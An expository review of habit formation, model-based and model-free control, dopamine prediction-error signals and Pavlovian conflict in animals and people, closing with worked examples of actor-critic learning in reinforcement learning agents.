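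The same paper explains why persistent responding in such tests is hard to interpret. If the difference in probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, pressing still earns more than not pressing, so a planner should press as much as before if pressing carries no penalty. Even when the difference is zero, pressing only wastes some effort. The warning about gold bars gave people a better reason to stop.

All these results might be null because laboratory training poorly imitates how people acquire habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, through spaced repetitions in familiar surroundings, whereas experiments fit the practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar room. The objection is reasonable, but it cannot explain why some experiments find clear effects of a few days' practice.

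### Responding before there is time to think

Those experiments restrict the time people have to prepare a response. In one by Hardwick and colleagues (2019), as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe it, participants learned which of four responses to make to each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four consecutive days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. They also controlled how long participants had between seeing a stimulus and having to respond.

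When people had little time to prepare a response, those with four days of practice made the old response to a changed stimulus significantly more often than those with one session. When they had longer to prepare, the effect of practice disappeared. The same people could therefore make either the old response or the new one, depending on the time available. Their correct responses show that they had learned the change, so they did not make the errors out of ignorance.

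A plausible account is that the stimulus brings the practised response to mind quickly, while the person works out the new one more slowly. If the person has to respond before working out the new response, only the old one is ready. With a little more time, the new response replaces the old one and the habit doesn't show in behaviour. People almost always have enough time in the snack and money tasks, where they press at their own pace.

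Slower correct responses can reveal the same competition. Martínez-López and colleagues found that people who had practised longer took more time to produce the correct new response. Luque and colleagues measured how much devaluation slowed people's correct responses. This slowing, called a switch cost, grew with training, but only under time pressure. Switch costs are useful evidence because they show that the old response can delay the new one even on trials where the planner controls what the person does.

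*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a task where people choose between the arms of a maze. Overtraining biased fast responses toward the old choice. In one version, participants no longer had to recall on each trial which of two plans applied. The experimenters expected this to make planning easier and so hide the habit, and in that version the effect of overtraining on slips was only a trend.

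The type of response may matter as well as the time people have to respond. To stop pressing for a snack, a person only has to do nothing, whereas people in the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues had to replace one response with another. Du and Haith (2025), also summarized by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, found that selecting and preparing a response becomes habitual more readily than starting a movement. If they are right, a task that only requires people to hold back would be poorly suited to detecting habits, even with a strict time limit.

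These experiments provide good evidence that practice leaves people with response tendencies that can conflict with what they know. By the standards of the earlier commuter example, this is interference. The old response sometimes overrides the new one and sometimes only delays it. This differs from the control by habit that researchers attribute to overtrained rats, which keep pressing throughout a test without time pressure. No well-replicated experiment has shown that a few days of training produces that kind of control in healthy people.

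The evidence for persistent conflict is weaker still. The disagreement in these tasks persists after people have correct information and at least some practice with the new responses. But a response that people have made for four days may simply need four days to fade, so a fair test would have to continue the new practice for at least as long as the original training and then check whether any interference remained.

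Errors made under time pressure are also limited evidence of what produced them. Hardwick and colleagues changed which responses to the stimuli were correct, but not the value of any outcome. The resulting errors could come from a cached value or from repetition alone, and if they came from repetition, reward would have trained the habit only indirectly.

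## Whether the brain's controllers learn from one dopamine signal

A practised response that returns under time pressure could come from a cached value or from repetition alone. Another way to distinguish them is to study the signals that train the brain. Bursts of dopamine activity resemble the reward prediction error. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) note in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* that, until recently, many studies assumed dopamine neurons send the same teaching signal to every part of the striatum. If that is right, reward trains habits directly, but if some parts of the striatum learn from a different error, habits may depend on reward much less directly.

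### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two controllers often favour different choices. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials in a brain scanner. On each trial, they first chose between two options. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other option's screen 30% of the time (a rare transition). Each screen offered two more options, which paid money with different probabilities. These payment probabilities drifted slowly during the experiment, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

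Suppose option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. Someone chooses A, reaches the blue screen by this rare transition, and wins money. A model-free controller now favours A because choosing A ended in a win. A planner raises its estimated chance of winning on the blue screen, say from 0.5 to 0.6, and leaves its estimate for the pink screen at 0.5. It then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, so it favours B. The controllers disagree even though both learned from the same win. If A had led to a win by the common transition, both would favour A.

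People's choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. In a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for planned ones.

Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, reflected planned values as well as model-free prediction errors, and reflected planned values more in people whose choices relied more on planning. They had expected it to follow only the model-free errors. If this is right, the error that supposedly trains the model-free controller already includes some information from the planner, which could help bring the two controllers into agreement. The evidence is indirect because the scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine. A simpler analysis of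 activity at the start of each trial found no significant effect of planning across the group, although the effect was larger in people who planned more.

### Planning, or confusion about the task

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue that much of the apparent mixture of model-based and model-free choice comes from participants misunderstanding the task. When they gave participants more detailed instructions, which used a story about magic carpets to explain every part of the task, choices became mostly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a later study, used these instructions and also gave participants a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials.

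Hare and Feher da Silva also showed that a pure planner with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mixture of two controllers. For example, someone might believe that choosing A brings good luck on whichever screen comes next. This person would choose A again after winning by a rare transition, as a model-free controller would, but would do so by planning with a false belief.

Later work also challenged the brain-imaging result. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023) argues that flaws in earlier analyses probably produced the mixed signal. After correcting those flaws, it reports no evidence of model-free errors in the ventral striatum. Another problem is that the original task gave people little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* mentions.

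However, detailed instructions might cause planning that would not otherwise occur. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version of the task without first explaining its structure. In the first 300 trials, people were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, with no significant difference between common and rare transitions. By the third session, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear evidence of planning. Planning then increased strongly among participants who received an explanation of the task. Simulated planners with three different false beliefs fit the choices worse than the standard models did.

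People without instructions therefore seem to rely on direct reinforcement, at least at first, and explaining the task can largely replace it with planning. So the two-step task is weak evidence that both controllers influence someone who understands it. The task is still useful for showing how the same reward can support different choices.

### The error that teaches a planner what follows what

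Participants in the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues learned something about the transitions before they used that knowledge to choose. In the first session, they took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one, apparently because they had begun to prepare for the more likely screen.

A reward prediction error cannot teach this by itself, because the more likely screen is not always the more rewarding one. A planner can learn the transition probabilities from state prediction errors, using this rule:

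T(s, a, s′) ← T(s, a, s′) + η[1 − T(s, a, s′)]

T is the planner's estimate of a transition probability, as in the earlier uncertainty model, and s′ is the situation that has just followed. The learning rate η is between 0 and 1, and the quantity in brackets is the state prediction error. The estimated probability of every other situation shrinks by the fraction η, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

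If the planner initially estimates a 0.5 chance that A leads to pink, and η is 0.2, one transition to pink raises this estimate to 0.6 and lowers the estimate for blue to 0.4. Winning money on the pink screen would not change either estimate.

Gläscher and colleagues taught people the transitions between states before giving them any rewards. They found activity that followed state prediction errors in the intraparietal sulcus and lateral prefrontal cortex, and activity that followed reward prediction errors mainly in the ventral striatum. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports a similar division in 28 people, with state errors in the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex. These results suggest that the two controllers have separate teaching signals, but they don't establish that dopamine trains only the model-free one.

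Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats that were learning about cues without reward. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. Later, B came with food and D did not. When A and C were then presented alone, rats in the control group spent more time at the food port during A than during C, even though A had never come with food. They had apparently learned that A leads to B and that B leads to food, and combined the two.

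In the first phase, before any of the cues predicted food, all four produced peaks of dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum and in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum. The peaks shrank over 12 trials as the cues became familiar, but they shrank faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C. In a second group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair, and the responses to B and D in the nucleus accumbens returned immediately. In a third group of six, they exchanged B and D, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine responses rose again, but more slowly, even though B and D still came second in their pairs. The signal therefore depended on which cue the rat expected, which novelty alone would not explain.

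The same recording sites also showed reward prediction errors once food was involved. Separate controllers thus need not have separate dopamine pathways, and a dopamine signal can carry information about more than reward. The final test fits less well, because control rats behaved differently towards A and C but their dopamine responses to the two cues were about the same. An earlier study had found that dopamine neurons fired more strongly for A than for C. Costa and colleagues consider it unlikely that their method missed a difference in dopamine release, and more likely that release follows a different time course from firing. The result still leaves some doubt about how closely dopamine release follows a planner's estimate of reward.

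### How repetition could train a habit

Habits may also have a teaching signal that doesn't depend on reward. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which animals tend to repeat actions that led to reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that he also proposed a less famous law of exercise, under which people tend to repeat past actions regardless of reward.

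Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which recent actions become stronger directly and the habit stores nothing about their outcomes. A simple rule of this kind is:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in situation s, from 0 to 1, and α is the learning rate. The quantity in brackets is the action prediction error, which is large when the action is unusual for that situation and close to 0 when it is habitual. The habit strength of every other action in that situation shrinks by the fraction α. The planner learns transitions by the same rule, but with the next situation in place of the agent's own action.

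When a rat presses a lever and gets no food, the two controllers change in opposite directions. The reward prediction error is negative, so the cached value of pressing falls, but the action prediction error is still positive, so the habit of pressing grows.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposed that different groups of dopamine neurons carry the errors that train the goal-directed and habit systems. In this model, the goal-directed system learns from reward prediction errors and chooses most actions early in training. The habit system learns from the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one, so it gradually learns to copy the goal-directed system.

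Later, the two systems choose together, and the more certain one has more influence. The habit works like a prior expectation about what to do, which the animal combines with its knowledge of which action would bring the reward it wants. Suppose the rat's habit is to press three times a second, but it no longer wants the pellets, so the goal-directed system favours not pressing. If both systems are equally certain and their uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the rat will press 1.5 times a second, halfway between the two.

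The model predicts that some dopamine neurons will respond to unusual actions whether or not they bring reward.

### Dopamine and unexpected actions in mice

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal of this kind. Mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. To get a reward, they then had to go to the left or right port, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. Mice without dopamine neurons projecting to the tail (rear part) of the striatum learned more slowly and were less accurate in the end, but they took no longer to move between ports.

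The researchers used a fluorescent sensor to compare dopamine in the tail of the striatum with dopamine in the ventral striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to reward. In the tail, it rose mainly when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, whether or not a tone had played. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. Changes in speed and turning angle did not explain most of the decline, which suggests that the response was not simply a signal of movement.

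The researchers then replaced a familiar sound with white noise. When the mice made the familiar movement after this new sound, the dopamine response in the tail increased. White noise alone produced no significant response when the mice were exploring an open arena. The response in the tail did not change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. It seemed to depend on how well the sound predicted the movement rather than on the movement's value.

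To test whether this signal could cause learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in one side of the tail as the mice made their choice, but only on trials in which the sound favoured the opposite side. Over the session, the mice developed a bias towards that opposite side. The stimulation did not affect the choice on the trial in which it occurred, so it was not simply pushing the mice to turn. Triggering dopamine release when the mice found out the outcome had no significant effect.

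Two further tests suggest that the stimulation was not acting as a reward. Mice did not come to prefer the place where they received it, and when they could freely choose a side, dopamine in the tail did not bias their choice, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum did. Natural variation in the signal also fit this account, since four mice were more likely to repeat a choice on the next trial after a larger response in the tail.

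Greenstreet and colleagues then modelled a controller that learns only from action prediction errors. It never learned the task, because it started by choosing left and right equally often and kept doing so. A controller that learned from reward could master the task alone, but the two learned faster together, because repetition further strengthened the correct choices once reward had made them more common.

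The mice showed a similar sequence. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials. In the model, control could pass to the habit without an arbitrator if the reward-trained system's action tendencies faded once its prediction errors became small. (That system has an actor and a critic, an arrangement that also appears in artificial agents.)

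The evidence that the tail lacks a reward signal has a weakness. Eight mice intended for recordings there did show reward responses, and the researchers excluded them because earlier work had not found such responses in the tail. They confirmed by microscopy that the recording fibres were outside the tail in six of the eight. They also found reward responses in the region just in front of the tail, so slightly misplaced fibres are a plausible explanation.

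Other dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum follow threats, and separate groups of neurons may produce them. The main result concerns one sound task and one region of the mouse brain. Greenstreet and colleagues hypothesize that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may carry action prediction errors. The idea that such a signal explains insensitivity to outcome devaluation comes from models rather than from a devaluation test in these mice.

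### What reward teaches the habit system

The dorsolateral striatum, the region that lesion studies link to habitual lever pressing, may learn from reward. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues recorded dopamine activity there and in the ventral and dorsomedial striatum while mice used odours to choose between two water ports. The signals in all three regions looked like reward prediction errors, but in the dorsolateral striatum reward responses were higher overall and did not dip when the outcome was worse than expected. A controller that learned from this signal would be trained directly by reward but would be slow to learn from disappointing outcomes.

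These findings weaken the assumption that one dopamine signal trains every controller in the same way. Reward may train one controller directly and another mostly through the actions the first one repeats. Both still depend on the same reward, but only the first estimates how much reward an action will bring. The earlier argument that the controllers should agree because they estimate the same quantity therefore does not apply to a habit built from repetition. The habit will agree with the first controller as long as its usual choices remain good.

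A repetition-based habit also responds differently to further training. In the earlier lever example, the cached value of pressing fell below that of grooming after fourteen presses that produced worthless pellets. If the rat instead had a repetition-based habit of pressing, with a strength of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.2, fourteen more presses would raise its strength to about 0.998, however bad the pellets were. If the rat groomed in the same situation, the habit's strength would fall below 0.5 after three trials.

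A habit of this kind could therefore produce persistent conflict if it controlled behaviour often enough to keep renewing itself. If the planner usually controlled behaviour instead, each alternative action would weaken the habit, and the disagreement would fade. Experiments on habits would need to record what the animal or person did during retraining, as well as how much reward was available. According to Nebe and colleagues, it is still an open empirical question whether people can form a habit through repetition alone, without reward.

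## Approaching a reward when approach loses it

Like a habit built from repetition, Pavlovian control can keep an animal doing something that loses it food, but it works through learned value. Once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, its instrumental controller can search for whatever action brings the food, while its Pavlovian controller produces a fixed response to the same prediction, usually approach. The two controllers produce the same action in most situations, so to separate them, an experimenter has to make approach lose the food.

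### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons will peck at a light that comes before food even if pecking earns them nothing. In a 1968 experiment by Brown and Jenkins, a key lit up and grain then arrived in a feeder below it, whatever the bird did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a review, reports that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, report that this procedure produces steady pecking sooner than rewarding birds only when they peck.

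Williams and Williams (1969) changed one rule so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the food for that trial. A bird could collect all the food by leaving the key alone. The birds pecked less than under the ordinary procedure, but they didn't stop, a result known as negative automaintenance. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, a later modelling paper, only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the available food. In the paper's simulations of the other pigeons, the simulated birds kept losing almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session.

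A cached value of pecking cannot explain this, because no peck ever brought food. Repetition might help sustain the pecking, but it does not explain why a light that predicts food makes birds start pecking.

The drop in pecking is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The birds may have learned that pecking cancelled the food. But each cancelled reward also made the light a poorer predictor of food, which would reduce pecking even in a bird under Pavlovian control alone. The experiment therefore shows that something other than reward for pecking sustains the behavior, but it doesn't show how much the birds knew about the rule.

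### Chicks that chase away their food

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a food cup they had already eaten from. Whenever a chick moved, the apparatus moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did. A chick that walked 10 cm towards the cup therefore ended up 10 cm farther from it, and could reach it only by walking away. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

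In each condition, half the chicks saw only the cup move, and half saw their entire surroundings move with it. Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup.

| How far the cup moved | Successful trials, surroundings moving too | Successful trials, cup moving alone |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | 22% | 35% |
| Half as far as the chick | 94% | 99% |

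When Hershberger switched off the apparatus at the end, the chicks that had done badly reached the cup on at least 97% of trials, so they were able and willing to walk to food.

Five of the ten chicks in the worst group never got past the easiest starting position. They may never have discovered that walking away worked. If so, Pavlovian approach had no instrumental preference to override. The chicks that saw only the cup move provide better evidence of conflict. All but one of them succeeded several times in a row from the farthest starting position, by walking to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Then every chick in the group got worse. They began turning towards the cup too early and chasing it away.

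One chick in the worst group did find a solution. It moved sideways along the runway, facing the wall above the cup, and lowered its head only when it was level with the tape. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others.

Hershberger attributed these results to visual feedback rather than Pavlovian value. He argued that an approaching animal moves to make an object grow larger in its view, and that reversing the effect of its movements turns this normally self-correcting process into a runaway one. This explains well why the sidestepping chick failed only when it looked at the cup. Under a Pavlovian account, approach should also be stronger when the cup predicts more food, but the experiment did not vary the amount.

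### How a good prediction favours a bad action

In the model of Dayan and colleagues, the reward that a cue predicts adds a push towards approach, whatever approach actually earns. A simple version of this idea is:

strength of acting = Q(act) + πV

strength of waiting = Q(wait)

Q(act) and Q(wait) are the instrumental values of the two actions, V is the value of the cue, and π is the weight of the Pavlovian push. The cue's value is an average of the rewards that have followed it, whichever action the agent took.

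Suppose that acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.8. The agent has learned both values and has always waited, so the cue's value is also 0.8. With a weight of 1, the strength of acting is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the agent acts. It does so even though every value it has learned is correct, because its earlier waiting gave the cue a high value, which is added to the strength of acting.

Acting loses rewards, so the cue's value falls. Once it drops below 0.6, the strength of acting falls below 0.8 and the agent waits again. The rewards return, the cue's value rises, and the agent goes back to acting. If the agent always takes the stronger action, the cue's value will end up close to 0.6. The agent will then wait on about two-thirds of trials, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and earn a quarter less than it could, however long training continues. An animal like this would keep switching between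 acting and waiting, and some of Williams and Williams's pigeons did alternate between pecking and not pecking.

The original model divides a fixed total weight between the two controllers:

strength of acting = (1 − ω)[Q(act) − V] + ωV

strength of waiting = (1 − ω)[Q(wait) − V]

Here ω is the weight of the Pavlovian controller, between 0 and 1. The quantity in brackets, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the agent's average result. The learned value V is therefore both the standard for judging actions and the source of the push. Setting ω to 0.5 gives the same preference as a weight of 1 in the simpler version. In the example, acting then has a strength of 0.1 and waiting has a strength of 0.

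Dayan and colleagues simulated a pigeon that always got food if it waited and never if it pecked. It eventually waited on nearly every trial with ω at 0.2, but on only about 40% with ω at 0.8. With ω at two-thirds, it would wait on exactly half of trials, however consistently it chose the stronger action.

The simulated pigeon meets the standard for persistent conflict because its stored action values are correct and further trials don't end the conflict. This result assumes that the Pavlovian controller's weight, ω, never changes, so how well it applies to real animals depends on whether they can learn to reduce it.

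### People who press when they should wait

Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, looked for the same push in 47 healthy adults. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract images, followed by a circle on the left or right of the screen. They could press a key to show which side the circle was on ("go") or do nothing ("no-go"). Two of the images offered a chance to win £1, and the other two carried a risk of losing £1. In each pair, the correct response was to press for one image and do nothing for the other. The correct response led to the better outcome 80% of the time, and the incorrect response 20% of the time. Participants had to learn the correct responses by trial and error, with 60 trials per image.

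*Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, a later drug study using the same task, reports the following accuracy for participants who took a placebo.

| Condition | Correct response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | 95.5% |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | 77.6% |
| No-go to win | Do nothing | 53.6% |
| No-go to avoid losing | Do nothing | 85.6% |

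Guitart-Masip and colleagues found the same pattern. People were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss, and better at holding back to avoid a loss than at holding back to win. The hardest condition, no-go to win, has the same odds as the worked example, so waiting is worth 0.8 and pressing 0.2.

The researchers fitted six learning models to people's choices. The best one used the formula above, plus a constant that made pressing more attractive for every image. It updated the cue's value and the action values from the same outcomes at the same rate. Models without the Pavlovian term could not reproduce the results, even when they allowed sensitivity to rewards to differ from sensitivity to losses.

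When an image threatens a loss, the cue's value is negative, so the Pavlovian term discourages pressing. In the model, this can trap a learner. Someone who never presses for the go-to-avoid image loses £1 on 80% of trials, which brings the cue's value to −0.8. Pressing is worth −0.2 on average, but with a Pavlovian weight of 1, and ignoring the general bias towards pressing, adding the cue's value lowers its strength to −1.0. Doing nothing has a strength of −0.8, so the person still doesn't press and continues to lose money. In the no-go-to-win condition, by contrast, missed rewards weaken the push to press that caused them.

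Only 26 of the 47 people met the researchers' accuracy standard in all four conditions. Some of the other 21 may have fallen short without being in conflict. Someone who happened to win after an early press might have kept pressing and never found out that doing nothing was better.

In brain scans of the successful learners, the inferior frontal gyrus, which helps to stop actions, was more active for images that called for doing nothing than for images that called for a press. The other participants showed no such increase. This suggests that the successful learners still had an impulse to press and were suppressing it, although the scans cannot show that this activity caused their success.

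Part of the bias may also come from instrumental learning itself. Swart and colleagues found that people learned faster from rewards for pressing than from rewards for doing nothing, and faster from punishments for pressing than from punishments for doing nothing. A learner like this would come to overvalue pressing for reward even without a separate Pavlovian controller.

The task's design also matters. In *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, participants offered rewards and participants threatened with punishments performed about equally well. Trials in that task didn't start with an image showing what was at stake, so the task may have lacked a cue strong enough to produce the push.

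### Learning how much control one has

Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that the brain adjusts the Pavlovian weight according to which controller predicts rewards better. The instrumental controller keeps a separate estimate for each action, while the Pavlovian one keeps a single estimate for each cue. The single estimate is more reliable when actions don't affect the outcome, because it uses all of the experience with that cue, but the separate estimates will eventually be more accurate if actions do matter.

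In their model, each outcome shifts weight towards the controller that gave that outcome the higher probability. Suppose the two controllers start with equal weight. The Pavlovian controller predicts reward with probability 0.5, while the instrumental one has learned that doing nothing brings reward with probability 0.75. If the person does nothing and gets the reward, the Pavlovian weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If no reward comes, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Since rewards come three times out of four, the Pavlovian weight falls on average over many trials.

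The experiments used coloured squares and had no losses. Pressing was correct for one square and doing nothing was correct for another, and each correct response brought a reward 75% of the time. The amount of control people had depended on a third square. In the low-control condition, it brought a reward half of the time whether or not they pressed. In the high-control condition, pressing brought a reward 80% of the time. Dorfman and Gershman measured the bias towards pressing as accuracy on the first square minus accuracy on the second. The bias was larger under low control, both in an experiment that compared different people (185 in the analysis) and in one that compared the same people across conditions (129). The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers excluded 140 of the 454 people they recruited for poor accuracy, including anyone below 30% in any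 condition, which probably removed some of the people with the strongest bias.

Brain activity partly supports the theory. In *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) found that a slow rhythm over the front of the brain varied with the model's estimates of control, and that these estimates predicted the Pavlovian influence on people's choices.

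However, *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* reports that, contrary to its prediction, people relied less on Pavlovian responses when they temporarily lost control of the outcomes. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* criticises the proposed measure of control because it can vary considerably even when a person's actual control stays the same. The paper instead sets the Pavlovian weight by how surprising recent outcomes have been, but acknowledges that this measure cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. An adjustable Pavlovian weight is plausible, but it is still unclear what adjusts it.

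### One learner in place of several

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, tried to explain these behaviours without separate controllers weighted against each other. Their simulated animal looks just far enough ahead to predict the results of going to a lever, going to the food tray and eating. For everything after that, it adds a cached value of the situation it expects to reach, so every choice uses both the prediction and the cached value.

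The simulated animal became less sensitive to outcome devaluation as training increased from 1 to 40 sessions. It quickly learned what each action led to, but its cached values grew slowly, so they influenced its choices more later in training. In this model, habit develops from this difference in learning speed, without any change in control.

The animal also went to the food tray more often during a cue that predicted food than during one that did not. In the model, this is a sensible choice, even though it looks like a Pavlovian response, because an animal already at the tray can eat sooner, and earlier rewards are worth more.

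The model also reproduced Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, in which a cue for a particular food makes an animal press a lever more if the lever earns the same food. The cue and the lever each raise the predicted amount of that food, and the model adds the two predictions. But after more training with the cue, the animal went to the tray more and pressed the lever less. The two responses therefore competed even though a single calculation produced both.

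Okitsu and Sakai acknowledge that the depth of the search affects the balance between planning and cached value, and that their simulated environment is very simple. They did not simulate a task in which approach cancels the food. In all of their simulations, the animal has to go to the tray to eat. Once the model had learned that pecking cancels the food, its search would favour stopping. The pigeons' behaviour is therefore still stronger evidence for a separate Pavlovian push than the behaviour this model explains.

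### Whether training removes the bias

An inherited tendency to approach signs of food saves an animal much learning. Dayan and colleagues expect the Pavlovian weight to be high because evolution has presumably selected responses that usually work. Approach usually does work, since food rarely retreats at twice the speed of the animal approaching it. The tendency helps pigeons when pecking brings the food, and it helps people in the two conditions of the Go/NoGo task where it favours the correct response. When experience is scarce, a simple rule can also be more accurate than a flexible one that has learned from a few lucky or unlucky trials.

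On this view, the bias works like a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence, so evidence should eventually outweigh it. In Dorfman and Gershman's experiments, the bias did decline over 40 trials with each square, and their model predicts that it will eventually disappear wherever actions affect rewards.

The pigeons do not fit this prediction well. They had complete control over the food, so an arbitrator that compares predictions should have quickly learned to ignore the Pavlovian controller. Suppose a bird knows exactly what each action brings, while the light predicts food half the time. Every trial then halves the odds in favour of the Pavlovian controller, and ten trials reduce them from even to about 1 in 1,000. The real birds kept pecking for much longer. They may have failed to learn the rule, or part of the Pavlovian push to peck may have a weight that experience cannot lower.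 Dorfman and Gershman leave negative automaintenance for future work.

Practice may also remove only half of the human bias. In an earlier experiment, Guitart-Masip and colleagues told people the rules and trained them to high accuracy. After that, the prospect of a reward no longer made it harder for them to hold back, but the prospect of a loss still made it harder for them to press.

In some animals, the problem appears only after training. In 1961, Breland and Breland described animals that learned to drop an object into a chute for food but later became unable to let go of it. Dayan and colleagues suggest that early in training, a planner can predict that holding on to the object means losing the food, which makes the Pavlovian response easier to suppress. As habit takes over, this prediction no longer guides the choice, and the Pavlovian response competes directly with a cached value.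 If they are right, inactivating the infralimbic cortex, which makes overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, should also reduce this misbehaviour.

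## Actor and critic in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers have to infer an animal's controllers from its behaviour and brain, whereas programmers write the parts of an artificial agent separately and can inspect the output of each. Many reinforcement learning agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value and trains the actor. Both learn from the same reward and even the same prediction error, so they are a good test of whether parts trained together can still conflict.

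### One error, two updates

After each action, the critic computes the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then uses δ twice:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + βδ

The first rule, the temporal-difference update, corrects the critic's estimate. In the second, θ(s, a) is the actor's preference for the action it has just taken, and β is here the actor's learning rate. The actor picks each action with probability proportional to e^θ, so a positive error makes the action more likely next time and a negative error less likely. Agents built from neural networks adjust many parameters instead of one number per action, but the tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes the same scheme for them, with one error training both actor and critic.

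Suppose a program can go left for a reward of 4 or right for a reward of 1, and the trial then ends. All estimates and preferences start at 0, and both learning rates are 0.5.

| Trial | Action | Reward | δ | New V | New preference for left | New preference for right | Chance of left next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | Left | 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 78% |
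| 3 | Right | 1 | −1.25 | 1.625 | 1.75 | −0.125 | 87% |

Going right earned a reward of 1 on both the first and third trials. The first reward strengthened the preference for going right because the critic's estimate was still 0, but the reward on the third trial weakened it because the estimate had risen to 2.25.

### What counts as disagreement

After the third trial, the critic's estimate of how good it is to be at the junction is 1.625. A critic that scores only situations gives no preference among actions, so it cannot conflict with the actor's choice, and it is not a controller in the sense used so far.

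Other critics score actions. In this example, such a critic would learn to score left at about 4 and right at about 1, while the actor still went right on some trials. This difference would not be an error in either one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) restates a standard theorem that, if the critic's scores are accurate, always taking the highest-scoring action improves on the policy the critic evaluates, unless that policy is already optimal. An accurate critic's ranking should therefore differ from the choices of any actor that can still improve, and training moves the actor towards that ranking.

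The actor and critic can also conflict because the critic still evaluates an earlier version of the actor. In the coffee example, a critic that learned while the actor usually left the house after grinding the beans will score grinding too low once the actor has learned to brew. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes this problem in language models. Some methods train a critic on a fixed collection of text from the original model, so its training doesn't include the text a better model would write.

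*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) explains that an actor trained to maximize the critic's scores drifts towards actions that the critic wrongly scores highly. People also call this exploitation of the critic's errors a mismatch, but the actor and critic favour the same action, which earns less than the critic predicts.

### Why the critic usually learns faster

The critic evaluates a policy that keeps changing, and the actor learns from estimates that are also changing. The usual solution is to make the actor learn more slowly than the critic. The policy is then almost fixed while the critic learns, so the estimates the actor uses are almost up to date.

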